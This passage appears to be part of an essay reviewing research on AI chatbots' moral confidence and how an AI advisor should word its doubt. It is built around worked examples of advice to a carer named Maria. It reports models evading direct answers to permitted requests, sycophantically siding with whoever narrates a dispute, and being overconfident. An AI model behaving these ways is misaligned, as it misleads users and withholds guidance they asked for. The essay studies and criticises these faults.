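*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 post-trained models. Across all the factual tasks, the models' confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. In one task, models estimated the age at which a person would die and the probability that this estimate was within a given number of years of the actual age. The six ordinary chat models gave an average probability of 66.5%, compared with 52.8% based on life tables. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem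 at length before answering, gave an average of 53.5%, compared with a true figure of 54.2%.

Post-training therefore doesn't have to leave a model overconfident in what it says. The reasoning models' guesses were hardly better than the chat models', so their advantage was mostly in estimating how good those guesses were. But arithmetic could settle the question they were given. On the hardest version of the task, the 11 models gave their guesses an average 34.2% chance of being right, when the real figure was 9.6%. They tended to be underconfident on easy versions. If moral dilemmas resemble hard factual questions in this respect, models will be most overconfident about the hardest dilemmas.

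### Rewarding good moral arguments

The most direct experiment on moral questions comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) hoped that a model would judge better if it learned to argue better. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that each one gave a character two duties that couldn't both be fulfilled. Gemma 4 E4B, a small, already post-trained model, argued each dilemma from five ethical positions, including utilitarianism and the ethics of care.

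The model wrote eight answers for every dilemma and position. It then compared all 28 pairs, in both orders, and the answers it judged better argued earned more reward. The researchers tested the model on questions it hadn't seen, before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma reversed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice avoided a direct answer | 25.5% | 6.2% |
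| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the narrator's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more decisive without improving its judgment, which is close to the definition of false moral confidence. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style, and the model used them far more on its second pass through the dilemmas than on its first. In one of its later answers, on state executions, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

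The model also used "may" and "might" more often and recognised slightly more of the ambiguous dilemmas as ambiguous (19.1%, up from 16.0%), so it didn't become simply dogmatic. The table overstates the gain in directness because the model scored its own advice. When a larger model scored the same replies, indirect answers fell by 10.6 points instead of 19.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried two variants of the training and got the same general pattern, but ran each only once. One AI judge rated the arguments, so the experiment can't show what human raters would have rewarded.

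After training, swapping the order of the options changed fewer of the model's verdicts. Anyone who tests moral confidence by checking whether a verdict survives rewording would have thought the model's confidence was better justified, even though it had not learned to give correct verdicts. When developers train a model for stability, its stability becomes weaker evidence of good judgment.

### Training can also produce evasion

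Ordinary post-training has pushed other models the opposite way. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three families of small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Among other tests, the models answered about 3,000 general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model judged whether each reply avoided direct guidance. The table shows how often the replies did.

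| Model | Type of request | Pretrained only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | General advice | 36.9% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | General advice | 58.8% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | General advice | 45.5% | 90.5% | 94.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Was I in the wrong? | 7.3% | 73.6% | 69.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Was I in the wrong? | 10.3% | 65.4% | 83.8% |
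| Tülu 3 8B | Was I in the wrong? | 11.9% | 69.6% | 82.7% |

People who answered the same requests were indirect only 18.7% of the time on general advice and 4.2% on the Reddit posts. The figures for the pretrained models are rough because they exclude incoherent replies, which made up more than half of what those models wrote.

For OLMo and Tülu, the largest rise in indirectness came from supervised fine-tuning. Before that stage, SmolLM3 had an extra round of training on reasoning examples, after which it was already indirect on 79.7% of general requests and 51.5% of the Reddit posts. That version wrote out its reasoning in its answers, so its scores are hard to compare with the others. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training contributes only a little to sycophancy, which they define to include dodging a direct answer as well as flattery. But the summary score behind that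 conclusion leaves out indirectness on the Reddit posts, where preference training added about 18 points for OLMo and 13 for Tülu. Preference training therefore seems to have contributed a good deal to evasion on the Reddit posts, the more clearly moral of the two sets of requests.

A model can reply indirectly even when it isn't uncertain. If it avoids direct guidance nine times out of ten, a user can learn almost nothing from its indirectness about whether a question is hard. Developers who train for caution in this way get a model that hedges often, but not in proportion to its uncertainty.

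Bhatia and colleagues show how training can make a model more neutral by accident. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two popular sets of example answers, WildChat or Alpaca, then asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to give neutral answers. About 72% of WildChat's relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's neutrality on immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Alpaca contained mostly supportive answers, and training on it made the same model more supportive of immigration but hardly more neutral.

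Developers use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. A chatbot's even-handedness about Maria's promise could likewise be a habit copied from an older chatbot, unrelated to how balanced the considerations are.

Preference training changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues traced this to the rated answers. In the two standard collections they examined, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. This limits how far the 60/40 example applies in practice, because a reward model can learn a preference for one verdict only if raters compare answers with different verdicts. If they don't, training mostly rewards differences in wording.

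When the researchers created pairs that did take opposing stances, DPO shifted the models' views considerably. PPO, which uses a separate reward model and a penalty for drifting, hardly moved them unless β was small, as the formula predicts. Even with one of the standard collections, the share of neutral answers fell by between 5 and 24 points in all nine combinations of three training methods and three topics, though Bhatia and colleagues call these shifts minimal. Preference training seems to have undone a little of the neutrality the models had learned through imitation.

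*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that values shift early, with the largest shifts in the first quarter of preference training. The study tracked how models balanced honesty against kindness, for example when telling someone that their cake was bad, across eight versions of this training. The starting model had a more lasting influence than the ratings or training method, so two companies that used identical ratings could still end up with quite different advisors.

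### Confidence in whatever the user thinks

A model can also become confident in a wrong judgment by agreeing with the person who asks. Yang and colleagues asked the finished versions of their models for one-word verdicts on Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed. SmolLM3 sided with the writer 65.6% of the time, OLMo 90.2% and Tülu 99.4%. In a second test, with about 1,600 pairs of posts describing the same conflict from each side, SmolLM3 told both narrators that they weren't at fault in 60.5% of the pairs, OLMo in 87.5% and Tülu in 99.7%. Models like these could tell Maria that she was right to move her father and also tell her brother that he was right to object.

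Tülu's figures are so high that they may not reflect deference, because a model that never blames anyone would get the same result regardless of who was speaking. The effect on Maria and her brother would be the same either way.

It is also unclear when the models acquired this tendency. Before post-training, each gave almost the same one-word answer to most posts regardless of their content, so there is no meaningful baseline. After supervised fine-tuning, all three sided with the post's author more than 80% of the time. Preference training then raised that rate slightly for OLMo and Tülu but lowered it from 81.7% to 54.2% for SmolLM3.

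To trace the source, Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing. Strengthening this pattern made SmolLM3 and Tülu noticeably more flattering. In all three model families, the answers raters preferred activated the pattern more than those they rejected, so the ratings favoured agreement. But the fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly on average as the preference data, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

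*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged an action or opinion independently with what they said when replying to the user. Models that partly agreed with an opinion when judging it independently often switched to full agreement or took no stance in their replies, so the user didn't get the qualified judgment. If a chatbot judging Maria's case independently would lean towards moving her father because of the children, but with reservations about the promise, it might tell her only that she is doing the right thing, or that only she can decide.

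### How strong is the causal case?

The evidence that post-training causes overconfidence is fairly strong for factual questions and weak for moral ones. For factual questions, researchers have measured the same models' confidence against known answers before and after training. For moral questions, the arithmetic shows how training could turn a divided vote into a near-certain verdict, and the DeepMind experiment shows that one kind of reward can make a model more decisive without making it wiser. None of these studies compared a model's stated confidence on moral questions, before and after ordinary preference training, with how divided informed people are.

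Comparing one stage of training with the next can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues point out that stronger models, which had already been through preference training, wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning. Human ratings could therefore have shaped the examples a new model imitates, even if its own preference training changes little. The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* slightly overstates what this evidence supports.

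Some moral inconsistencies appear before any post-training. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether OLMo 3 chose the same option when judging a situation as when acting in it. The pretrained model gave rule-breaking options about four percentage points more probability when acting than when judging, and a gap remained after post-training. The study treats the pretrained figure cautiously because pretrained models respond oddly to being addressed directly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions across seven sets of models and found that their internal structure for representing moral language develops during pretraining. Post-training changed parts of this structure in ways that varied by model family.

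Post-training acts on moral habits that a model already has, so developers can't assume that removing one training stage would leave a model that expresses uncertainty honestly. They also shouldn't assume that a chatbot gives firm moral answers because raters wanted them.

### Training on the spread of judgments

In the 60/40 example, the raters' disagreement becomes a small gap between two scores in the reward model, and training then pushes the assistant toward the higher-scoring answer. Developers could instead use the same ratings to train the assistant to state how people divide, with a squared-error penalty that makes 60% the best estimate. The assistant would then report the split accurately instead of giving a 99% verdict.

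Developers could also make the assistant's verdicts vary as much as people's do. With β at 1 and an assistant that starts evenly divided, the formula gives exactly 60/40. But such a strong penalty would also hold back changes developers want. Hu and colleagues suggest other methods, including preference models that reward a varied set of answers instead of a single best one. Varied answers make sense for fiction or for simulating a survey, but they would serve Maria badly. She would have a 40% chance of hearing "keep him at home" and wouldn't know that the next person would probably hear the opposite. For advice, it seems better to train what the assistant says about its confidence than to randomise its verdicts.

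The assistant also has to learn which questions divide people. Fine-tuning on people's choices about kidney patients taught models to express indecision more often, but not reliably in the right cases. And someone has to choose which informed people's judgments count.

The exact form of the reward matters too. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses several ways of rewarding a model for its answers and its stated confidence. Rewarding only correct answers puts no pressure on stated confidence in either direction. Other rewards are highest when the model is honest but still lean one way. For one of them, the expected reward for stating confidence *c* when the true chance of being right is *p* is

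[(pk + 1) × ln(ck + 1) − ck] ÷ [(k + 1) × ln(k + 1) − k],

where *k* is a number the developer chooses. Take *k* = 10 and a true chance of 50%. Saying 50% earns 0.351, saying 70% earns 0.334 and saying 30% earns 0.325. Honesty is best, but overstating by 20 points costs less than understating by 20 points, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to err upwards. A squared-error penalty treats both mistakes equally.

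Luo and colleagues' remedy doesn't require knowing the correct answers, which makes it tempting for moral questions. It makes a post-trained model's internal probabilities less extreme, using the pretrained version as a guide, without changing which answer the model ranks first. On factual questions, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 points to 2 for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 24 to 5 for Gemma 3 27B.

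But the method assumes that the pretrained model is well calibrated, which is doubtful for moral verdicts because Yang and colleagues' pretrained models gave nearly the same answer to almost every post. Less extreme probabilities also wouldn't change what Maria reads if the chatbot always gives its most likely answer in the same firm words.

Better examples for supervised fine-tuning may be a more practical remedy, since several of these habits can begin at that stage. Developers could include firm answers to clear questions and qualified verdicts on hard ones, instead of copying an older model's neutrality on every question. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried something similar without training, by putting four chosen examples before each question. The original model then sided with the narrator on 26.8% of posts instead of 45.3%, and almost never avoided a direct answer. But other faults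 became more common. The model accepted the narrator's framing on 29% of posts, up from 5.2%, and called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from five.

Hu and colleagues argue that a model can reliably estimate its own uncertainty without displaying it every time. It could use the estimate to decide when to ask a question or suggest another source of help. This is their reply to people who object that calibration isn't worth the trouble because users want a single confident answer.

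Current models aren't good at acting on their doubt, even when they can report it. Wang and colleagues let models answer or abstain on difficult questions, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost up to 100. With a ten-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure. In tests with penalties of ten points or more, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67% on the hardest set of questions, yet it and the other models almost never abstained. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. A chatbot trained only to report its doubt might tell Maria that it is 60% sure, then advise her to sign the care-home contract tomorrow without first suggesting that she ask her father.

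## How should an AI advisor word its doubt?

A model could have the right amount of doubt about Maria's promise and still express it in a way that misleads or offends her. Developers have published some guidance on this. Experiments on human and machine advisors mostly tested one feature of an answer at a time, so recommending a complete answer requires combining their findings and guessing at some of the steps.

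### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its chatbot to have. Anthropic says its central aim is for Claude to be good and wise in real decisions, including "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". Mowshowitz's blog post *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage in which the company is "less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing" than in whether Claude can act ethically in a specific situation. Anthropic hopes that Claude, like people, can try to be good without first settling the hard philosophical questions.

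rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, quotes a version of the text that mentions "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions", the latter being views about what morality is. It says only that it's possible to try for this, and rickmossart wants firmer guidance for such an influential system. That is a fair complaint, though firmer guidance would have to say what calibration means for a question with no answer key.

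Anthropic wants Claude to show professional reserve on contested political and social questions. Lawfare criticizes the constitution for mostly leaving Claude to weigh competing values itself, and for using the values of rich Western democracies, which centre on the individual's autonomy and wellbeing. An advisor that starts from individual wellbeing will probably lean towards moving Maria's father, while one that starts from what children owe their parents may not. Maria can spot a value she doesn't share only if the advisor tells her which way it leans and why.

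OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company wants its models to be truthful about what they are uncertain of and to approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) says more loosely that the model can take a side when asked.

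The difference between those two descriptions matters here because someone who asks "Should I move him?" has asked the chatbot to take a side but hasn't asked it to argue from a particular perspective.

In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) explained the objective default in more detail. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe laws, norms and cultural views "without taking a stance". But it should clearly state that genocide and slavery are wrong, and avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" where there is no moral ambiguity.

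Those are mostly public questions. In a closer example, someone's feelings about a relationship have changed, and the reply OpenAI approves of helps them think back to when the change began. A reply that tells them the relationship is over breaks the rules because it "Answers the question for the user". In another approved reply, the assistant jokes about flipping an imaginary coin when a user insists that it pick a side in a debate. The joke is harmless there, but Maria would be right to find such a reply insulting.

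An assistant asked whether it believes in affirmative action may reply, "I don't have any opinions on that". For many models this is doubtful, because when researchers make them choose, they pick the same side of most dilemmas nearly every time. They behave as if they had an opinion, whatever is going on inside them. A chatbot that would recommend the move in nineteen conversations out of twenty shouldn't tell Maria that it has no view.

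The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec is more useful to Maria. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, without treating its guess about what they will decide as a decision they have already made. This would still let the model favor one option, provided Maria can see that preference and reject it.

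Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. He also thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about difficult cases. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Under either company's approach, a model still has to choose the wording of its answer to Maria.

### Four answers to Maria

The chatbot could give her a firm verdict:

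> You should move him. Neither of you knew what his illness would involve when you made that promise, so it doesn't bind you now. Your children need you, and he'll be safer with staff who are awake at night.

This is easy to act on, and it gives reasons. But it treats two open questions as settled: how her father would do in a care home and whether her promise still binds her. She may not correct for that. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* argues that moral claims feel more like facts than opinions, which makes advice with a lot of moral justification especially convincing. It also describes a 2023 study in which people who read a model's moral advice said it hadn't swayed them, but were more inclined to act on it than people who hadn't read it.

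A neutral survey avoids this problem:

> Some people believe you should keep a promise to a parent no matter what, and others believe an illness like this changes what the promise requires of you. Some families manage with help at home, and others find a care home works better. Only you can decide what is right for your family.

Every sentence is true, but Maria could have written them all herself. If the chatbot does favor one view, it hides this by only surveying them, and she may start guessing its preference from which view it listed first.

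A third chatbot gives a direction but hedges throughout:

> It might be worth considering whether a care home could be an option at some point. Your promise may possibly mean something slightly different now, although it could still matter. Your children would perhaps benefit from more sleep, but every family is different and I could be wrong.

The chatbot sounds as unsure about whether tired children need sleep as it does about the promise, so she can't tell from its hedges which parts of the advice are weak. In the puzzle experiment, badly placed hedges led people to turn down correct moves.

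The last answer puts the doubt where it belongs:

> From what you've told me, things can't go on as they are, because your father isn't safe when he wanders at night and your children need sleep and more of your time. Your promise to him and your duties to your children are serious, and I don't think you can fully honour both. You would lose your job if you kept him at home, but moving him would take him from the home he wanted to stay in. People vary a lot in how well they settle in a care home, and his doctor can judge better than I can how he would do. Even if we knew that, I'd be unsure how far the promise binds you, since neither of you knew what his illness would involve. I lean slightly towards moving him because of what your children stand to lose. I'd think again if someone could stay with him at night, or if he still remembers the promise and dreads leaving. If it wouldn't upset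 him, you could ask him on one of his good days what he would want now.

The table takes its eight sentences in order. None of the supporting experiments tested this wording, and most of them tested human speakers.

| What the sentence does | Finding or argument behind it | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| States what isn't in doubt | In the puzzle experiment, well-placed hedges helped people only because the sound moves carried none | Large: the puzzle had right answers |
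| Names two serious duties | Robert looked better when he agonised over two sick boys | Large: onlookers were judging a human decision maker |
| States what each option costs | An argument about honesty, not an experiment | Entirely: mentioning the job may lose some goodwill |
| Puts the factual doubt in the world | Gaertig and Simmons found that people accept uncertain forecasts but mark down an advisor who is "not sure" | Small for the facts themselves |
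| Separates out the moral doubt | Theisen found that people distinguish the two kinds; Everett and colleagues found that speakers who would sacrifice one person for five seemed more moral if they found it difficult | Large: trust didn't clearly rise, and a hesitant robot got no such credit |
| Gives a lean, its strength and a reason | Silver and Shaw found that people trusted open disagreement more than neutrality | Moderate: the topics were public controversies, and nobody varied the strength of the lean |
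| Says what would change the lean | Myers and Everett found less trust in an advisor that changed its verdict without explanation | Large: they didn't test conditions stated in advance |
| Recommends a safe next step firmly | Asking helps if he releases her and does no harm if he doesn't | None in the reasoning; how people would react is untested |

The fifth sentence is the riskiest. People rated forecasters lower for phrases like "I'd be unsure", and from a chatbot the phrase could confirm a suspicion that machines aren't competent to discuss promises. The chatbot can't attribute this doubt to the world, as it did with the care home, because the doubt isn't about anything that will happen. But it can explain why it is unsure, so that Maria can challenge its reasons. She might reply that her father knew what dementia would involve because he had nursed his own mother through it, which would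 be a good reason for the chatbot to give the promise more weight.

The chatbot's answer is also long for someone reading at two in the morning. Putting its tentative recommendation first would suit a reader who wants it at once, but she might stop there and miss the conditions that could reverse it. If the chatbot has to be brief, it could keep the recommendation, the reason for it and the suggestion that she ask her father, then offer to explain the rest.

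The sentence about the doctor could also point Maria to other families. Scientific American describes an experiment in which students about to speed-date read either a profile of the person they would meet or another student's account of the experience. They expected the profile to be more useful, but those who read the account predicted their own experience more accurately. By analogy, Maria may learn more from someone whose parent lives in the care home than from its brochure.

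### When there is nothing to weigh

Suppose that Daniel, who owns a care home, asks a chatbot whether he should give his residents sedatives they don't need. They would sleep through the night, and he would save the £30,000 a year he pays a second night carer. A chatbot that had learned to treat every moral question like Maria's might write:

> This is a difficult decision. A second carer is expensive, while sedation carries risks that have to be weighed against the home's finances. I lean towards keeping the carer, though I can see both sides.

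It reaches the right conclusion, but the doubt is false. Informed people don't divide over drugging healthy residents to save on wages, no serious moral theory permits it, and telling the story in a different order doesn't help. It is also likely to offend, as Robert did when he agonised before saving a child at the hospital's expense. Researchers disagree about whether people object to weighing a sacred value or just to dithering over an easy question, but a short answer avoids both:

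> No. Drugging people who don't need it harms them, and saving money doesn't make that right. If you can't afford the second carer, I can help you look at your rota and your fees.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives a comic example of the same mistake. The assistant breaks the rules if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and it replies that this is a complex question with many perspectives.

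Daniel's question is easy, but not because it mentions money. A health service that turns down a very expensive drug to treat other patients faces a real conflict, and an advisor that refused to discuss the price would be useless to it. Maria's salary belongs in her decision for a similar reason. The advisor should ask what else the money would pay for, and for whom. If Daniel's home would close without the saving, his residents could lose their places, and the chatbot should take that seriously. That would be a reason to look for funding or talk to the residents' families, but it wouldn't justify sedating people who don't need it.

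The chatbot can be firm about the plan without being firm about every related question. It should say, for example, that whether medication might help one agitated resident is a factual question for her doctor.

### Is it manipulative to choose words that avoid outrage?

The fourth answer to Maria describes her choice as a conflict between two duties, and people react more mildly to such conflicts than to trades between a duty and money. A critic could say that the chatbot chose this description to get her to accept the advice. The worry is serious, because the same technique would help a son who wants to protect his inheritance defend a cheaper care home by citing his children's future. His discomfort when someone mentions the inheritance may be the only thing making him reconsider, and an advisor that spared him that discomfort would be helping him deceive himself.

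A true description isn't enough. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) points out that there are many ways to deceive people using only true facts. OpenAI's 2025 Spec lists selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints among the ways an assistant could improperly steer someone.

Under a better test, the description must be true of the particular case, and it must state the drawbacks of each option, including those that make the advice less attractive. The fourth answer passes because it mentions Maria's job and her father's loss of his home as well as her children's needs. The son's description fails the second condition if it leaves out the inheritance, even if his children would benefit. Robert's hospital could still talk about future patients, as long as it also said that a five-year-old would go without his transplant.

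Developers could check the second condition with a method adapted from Stray's proposal for political topics. He suggests that an answer is neutral if equal percentages of people on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and those percentages are as high as possible. For Maria, a developer could show the chatbot's description to people who would move her father and to people who would keep him at home. If 80% of the first group thought it fair but only 45% of the second did, it would probably be missing something the second group cares about. The check works only when both sides are reasonable, so it wouldn't suit Daniel's case, where an answer that satisfied both him and his residents would be a bad one.

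None of this removes the advisor's influence. Even the order in which it presents the considerations might affect what Maria decides. Every description of her situation has some order and emphasis, and leaving these to habit doesn't make the description fairer. Describing a choice differently can also help people find options they had missed. According to Scientific American, people who see smoking or gun ownership as a moral matter are less likely to support policies that reduce the harm, because those policies still allow the behaviour. If Maria thinks only about whether she is breaking her word, she may not look for a night carer who would let her keep her word.

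### Should an AI only ask questions?

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have proposed a "Socratic assistant", an AI that would help people reason about moral questions without deciding for them. It would question their reasons, supply facts and point out gaps in their logic.

There are good reasons to do this. ChatGPT's verdicts moved people's moral judgments as much without arguments as with them, so Maria might adopt the chatbot's leaning without thinking it through. If she is like most of Theisen's participants, she is partly trying to find out what her own values are, and nobody else can do that for her. Scientific American adds that people who ask for moral advice often want closeness more than instruction, and a good question shows more interest in her than a verdict does.

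But questions can steer people too, and less openly. "Have you thought about what this is doing to your children?" pushes Maria towards moving her father, while "How would your father feel if you broke your word?" pushes her against it. A chatbot that leans towards the move but may only ask questions will probably ask more of the first kind. Maria can argue with "I lean towards moving him" more easily than with a series of questions that all point the same way.

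If she has asked which way the chatbot leans, withholding the answer may also seem dishonest. OpenAI's 2025 Spec treats it as a lie to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. It is debatable whether a model's leaning counts as such information, but someone who asks a direct question, gets five questions back and later learns that the chatbot had a view all along could reasonably feel toyed with.

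The advisor can do both if it asks only questions whose answers could change its advice. In the earlier arithmetic, with a 60% chance that the promise still binds Maria, moving her father had an expected value of +2 and keeping him at home had a value of 0. Now suppose a conversation with him would settle whether she is bound. If she is, she keeps him at home, which scores 0. If she isn't, she moves him, which scores +20. Before she knows what he will say, the expected value of asking first is

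0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = +8.

Asking before deciding is therefore worth six points more than moving him straight away. In practice, he may be too confused to give a useful answer, and the gain shrinks as that becomes more likely. By the same reasoning, a question that couldn't change the decision doesn't help make it, though asking may still be kind.

The chatbot should ask about facts, such as whether her father remembers the promise, before it says which way it leans. Otherwise, it may soon have to change its answer. It should be more careful about asking which way she leans, because models tend to agree with whoever is telling the story, and her answer could bias the opinion she came for. If she doesn't want more questions, the chatbot should give its tentative view based on what it knows and say which missing fact matters most.

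### Would a number be clearer?

Maria might take "not strongly" to mean anything from 51% to 75%. Giving a number seems more honest, and people don't rate forecasters lower for giving probabilities. In *I Don't Know*, Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) describe CERTA, a system they built to express certainty in both words and numbers and tested partly on moral questions. Their motivating example is ChatGPT-4o, which chose honesty with no sign of doubt when asked whether honesty or kindness matters more.

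CERTA answers a question from a passage of text. It converts the question, the passage and the answer into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar two vectors *a* and *b* are by the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|).

The fullest version of CERTA drafts an answer, then averages three similarity scores that compare the question with the passage, the passage with the answer, and the answer with the question. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1. The system then tells the language model that this average is its certainty and has it answer again. The test set paired each of 30 questions with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant passage, for 90 items. Di Scala and colleagues report that CERTA helped identify uncertain answers, agreed too readily in fewer cases, and was cautious when asked for moral judgments.

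The scores may contribute little to that caution, because every version of CERTA also instructs the model to be honest about its certainty. The scores also don't measure moral confidence. Suppose the system finds a good article about dementia and care homes, and the three similarities for Maria's question are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Its certainty is then 0.8, although nothing in the calculation concerns her promise. "You should move him" and "You should keep him at home" would probably get similar scores, because they are about the same subject and use nearly the same words. Maria would read "80% certain" as the chance that the advice is right, but it mostly means that the answer is similar to the question and the article. For a question about what the home charges, a low score could be a helpful warning that the answer has no basis in the source.

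Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, avoid percentages because people often misread them. Their system labels the uncertainty of each answer as high, medium or low and responds according to a fixed rule. If uncertainty is high, it gives a warning and refers the user to an expert. If it is medium, the system gives a partial answer with a source to check, and if it is low, a full answer with a disclaimer. In one illustration, a question about how soon rooftop solar panels in Ontario would pay for themselves has low uncertainty, and one about whether Canada's climate law alone could keep global warming below 1.5°C has high uncertainty. Anyone can read the rules, and a developer can change the policy by editing a few lines, which is much easier than changing behavior a model learned in training.

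Both of those questions are factual, and the scheme fits Maria's less well. A single label can't show that the chatbot is unsure about the promise but quite sure that the children need sleep. The label may also be wrong, because the system can assign it by checking how much the model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. A model that gives the same moral verdict every time would get a "low" label and answer her in full. If the label were "high", the system would send her to a qualified expert. That makes sense for dementia, but there is no agreed expert on promises, and expertise doesn't guarantee good advice. Scientific American mentions word-search experiments in which people coached by top scorers did no better than those coached by low scorers.

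Even for low uncertainty, the scheme's standard wording is that the answer "should be considered as a recommendation, not a definitive judgment". Daniel, who is thinking of drugging his residents, would get this disclaimer, and it is the wrong thing to tell him.

A more basic problem is that "60%" could mean several things in Maria's case: the chance that the promise binds her, the chance that moving him is right, the share of informed people who would approve, or how often the chatbot would repeat its verdict. These figures can differ. In the earlier arithmetic, 60% was the chance that the promise bound her, so "I'd move him (60%)" would have misled her about how sure the advisor was of the move.

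An advisor that gives a number should say what the number refers to. If Maria asks how sure the chatbot is, it could reply, "I think there's about a 60% chance that your promise still binds you, but I'd move him anyway because your children have more to lose." It should add that the figure is a rough judgment, since a model's stated confidence on factual questions mostly predicts whether it will stick to its answer. For factual doubts where data exist, counts may work better than percentages. Atf and Lewis cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that people reason more accurately with natural frequencies, such as "seven families in ten", than with percentages. If the care home keeps records of how new residents settle in, the chatbot can suggest that Maria ask for them.
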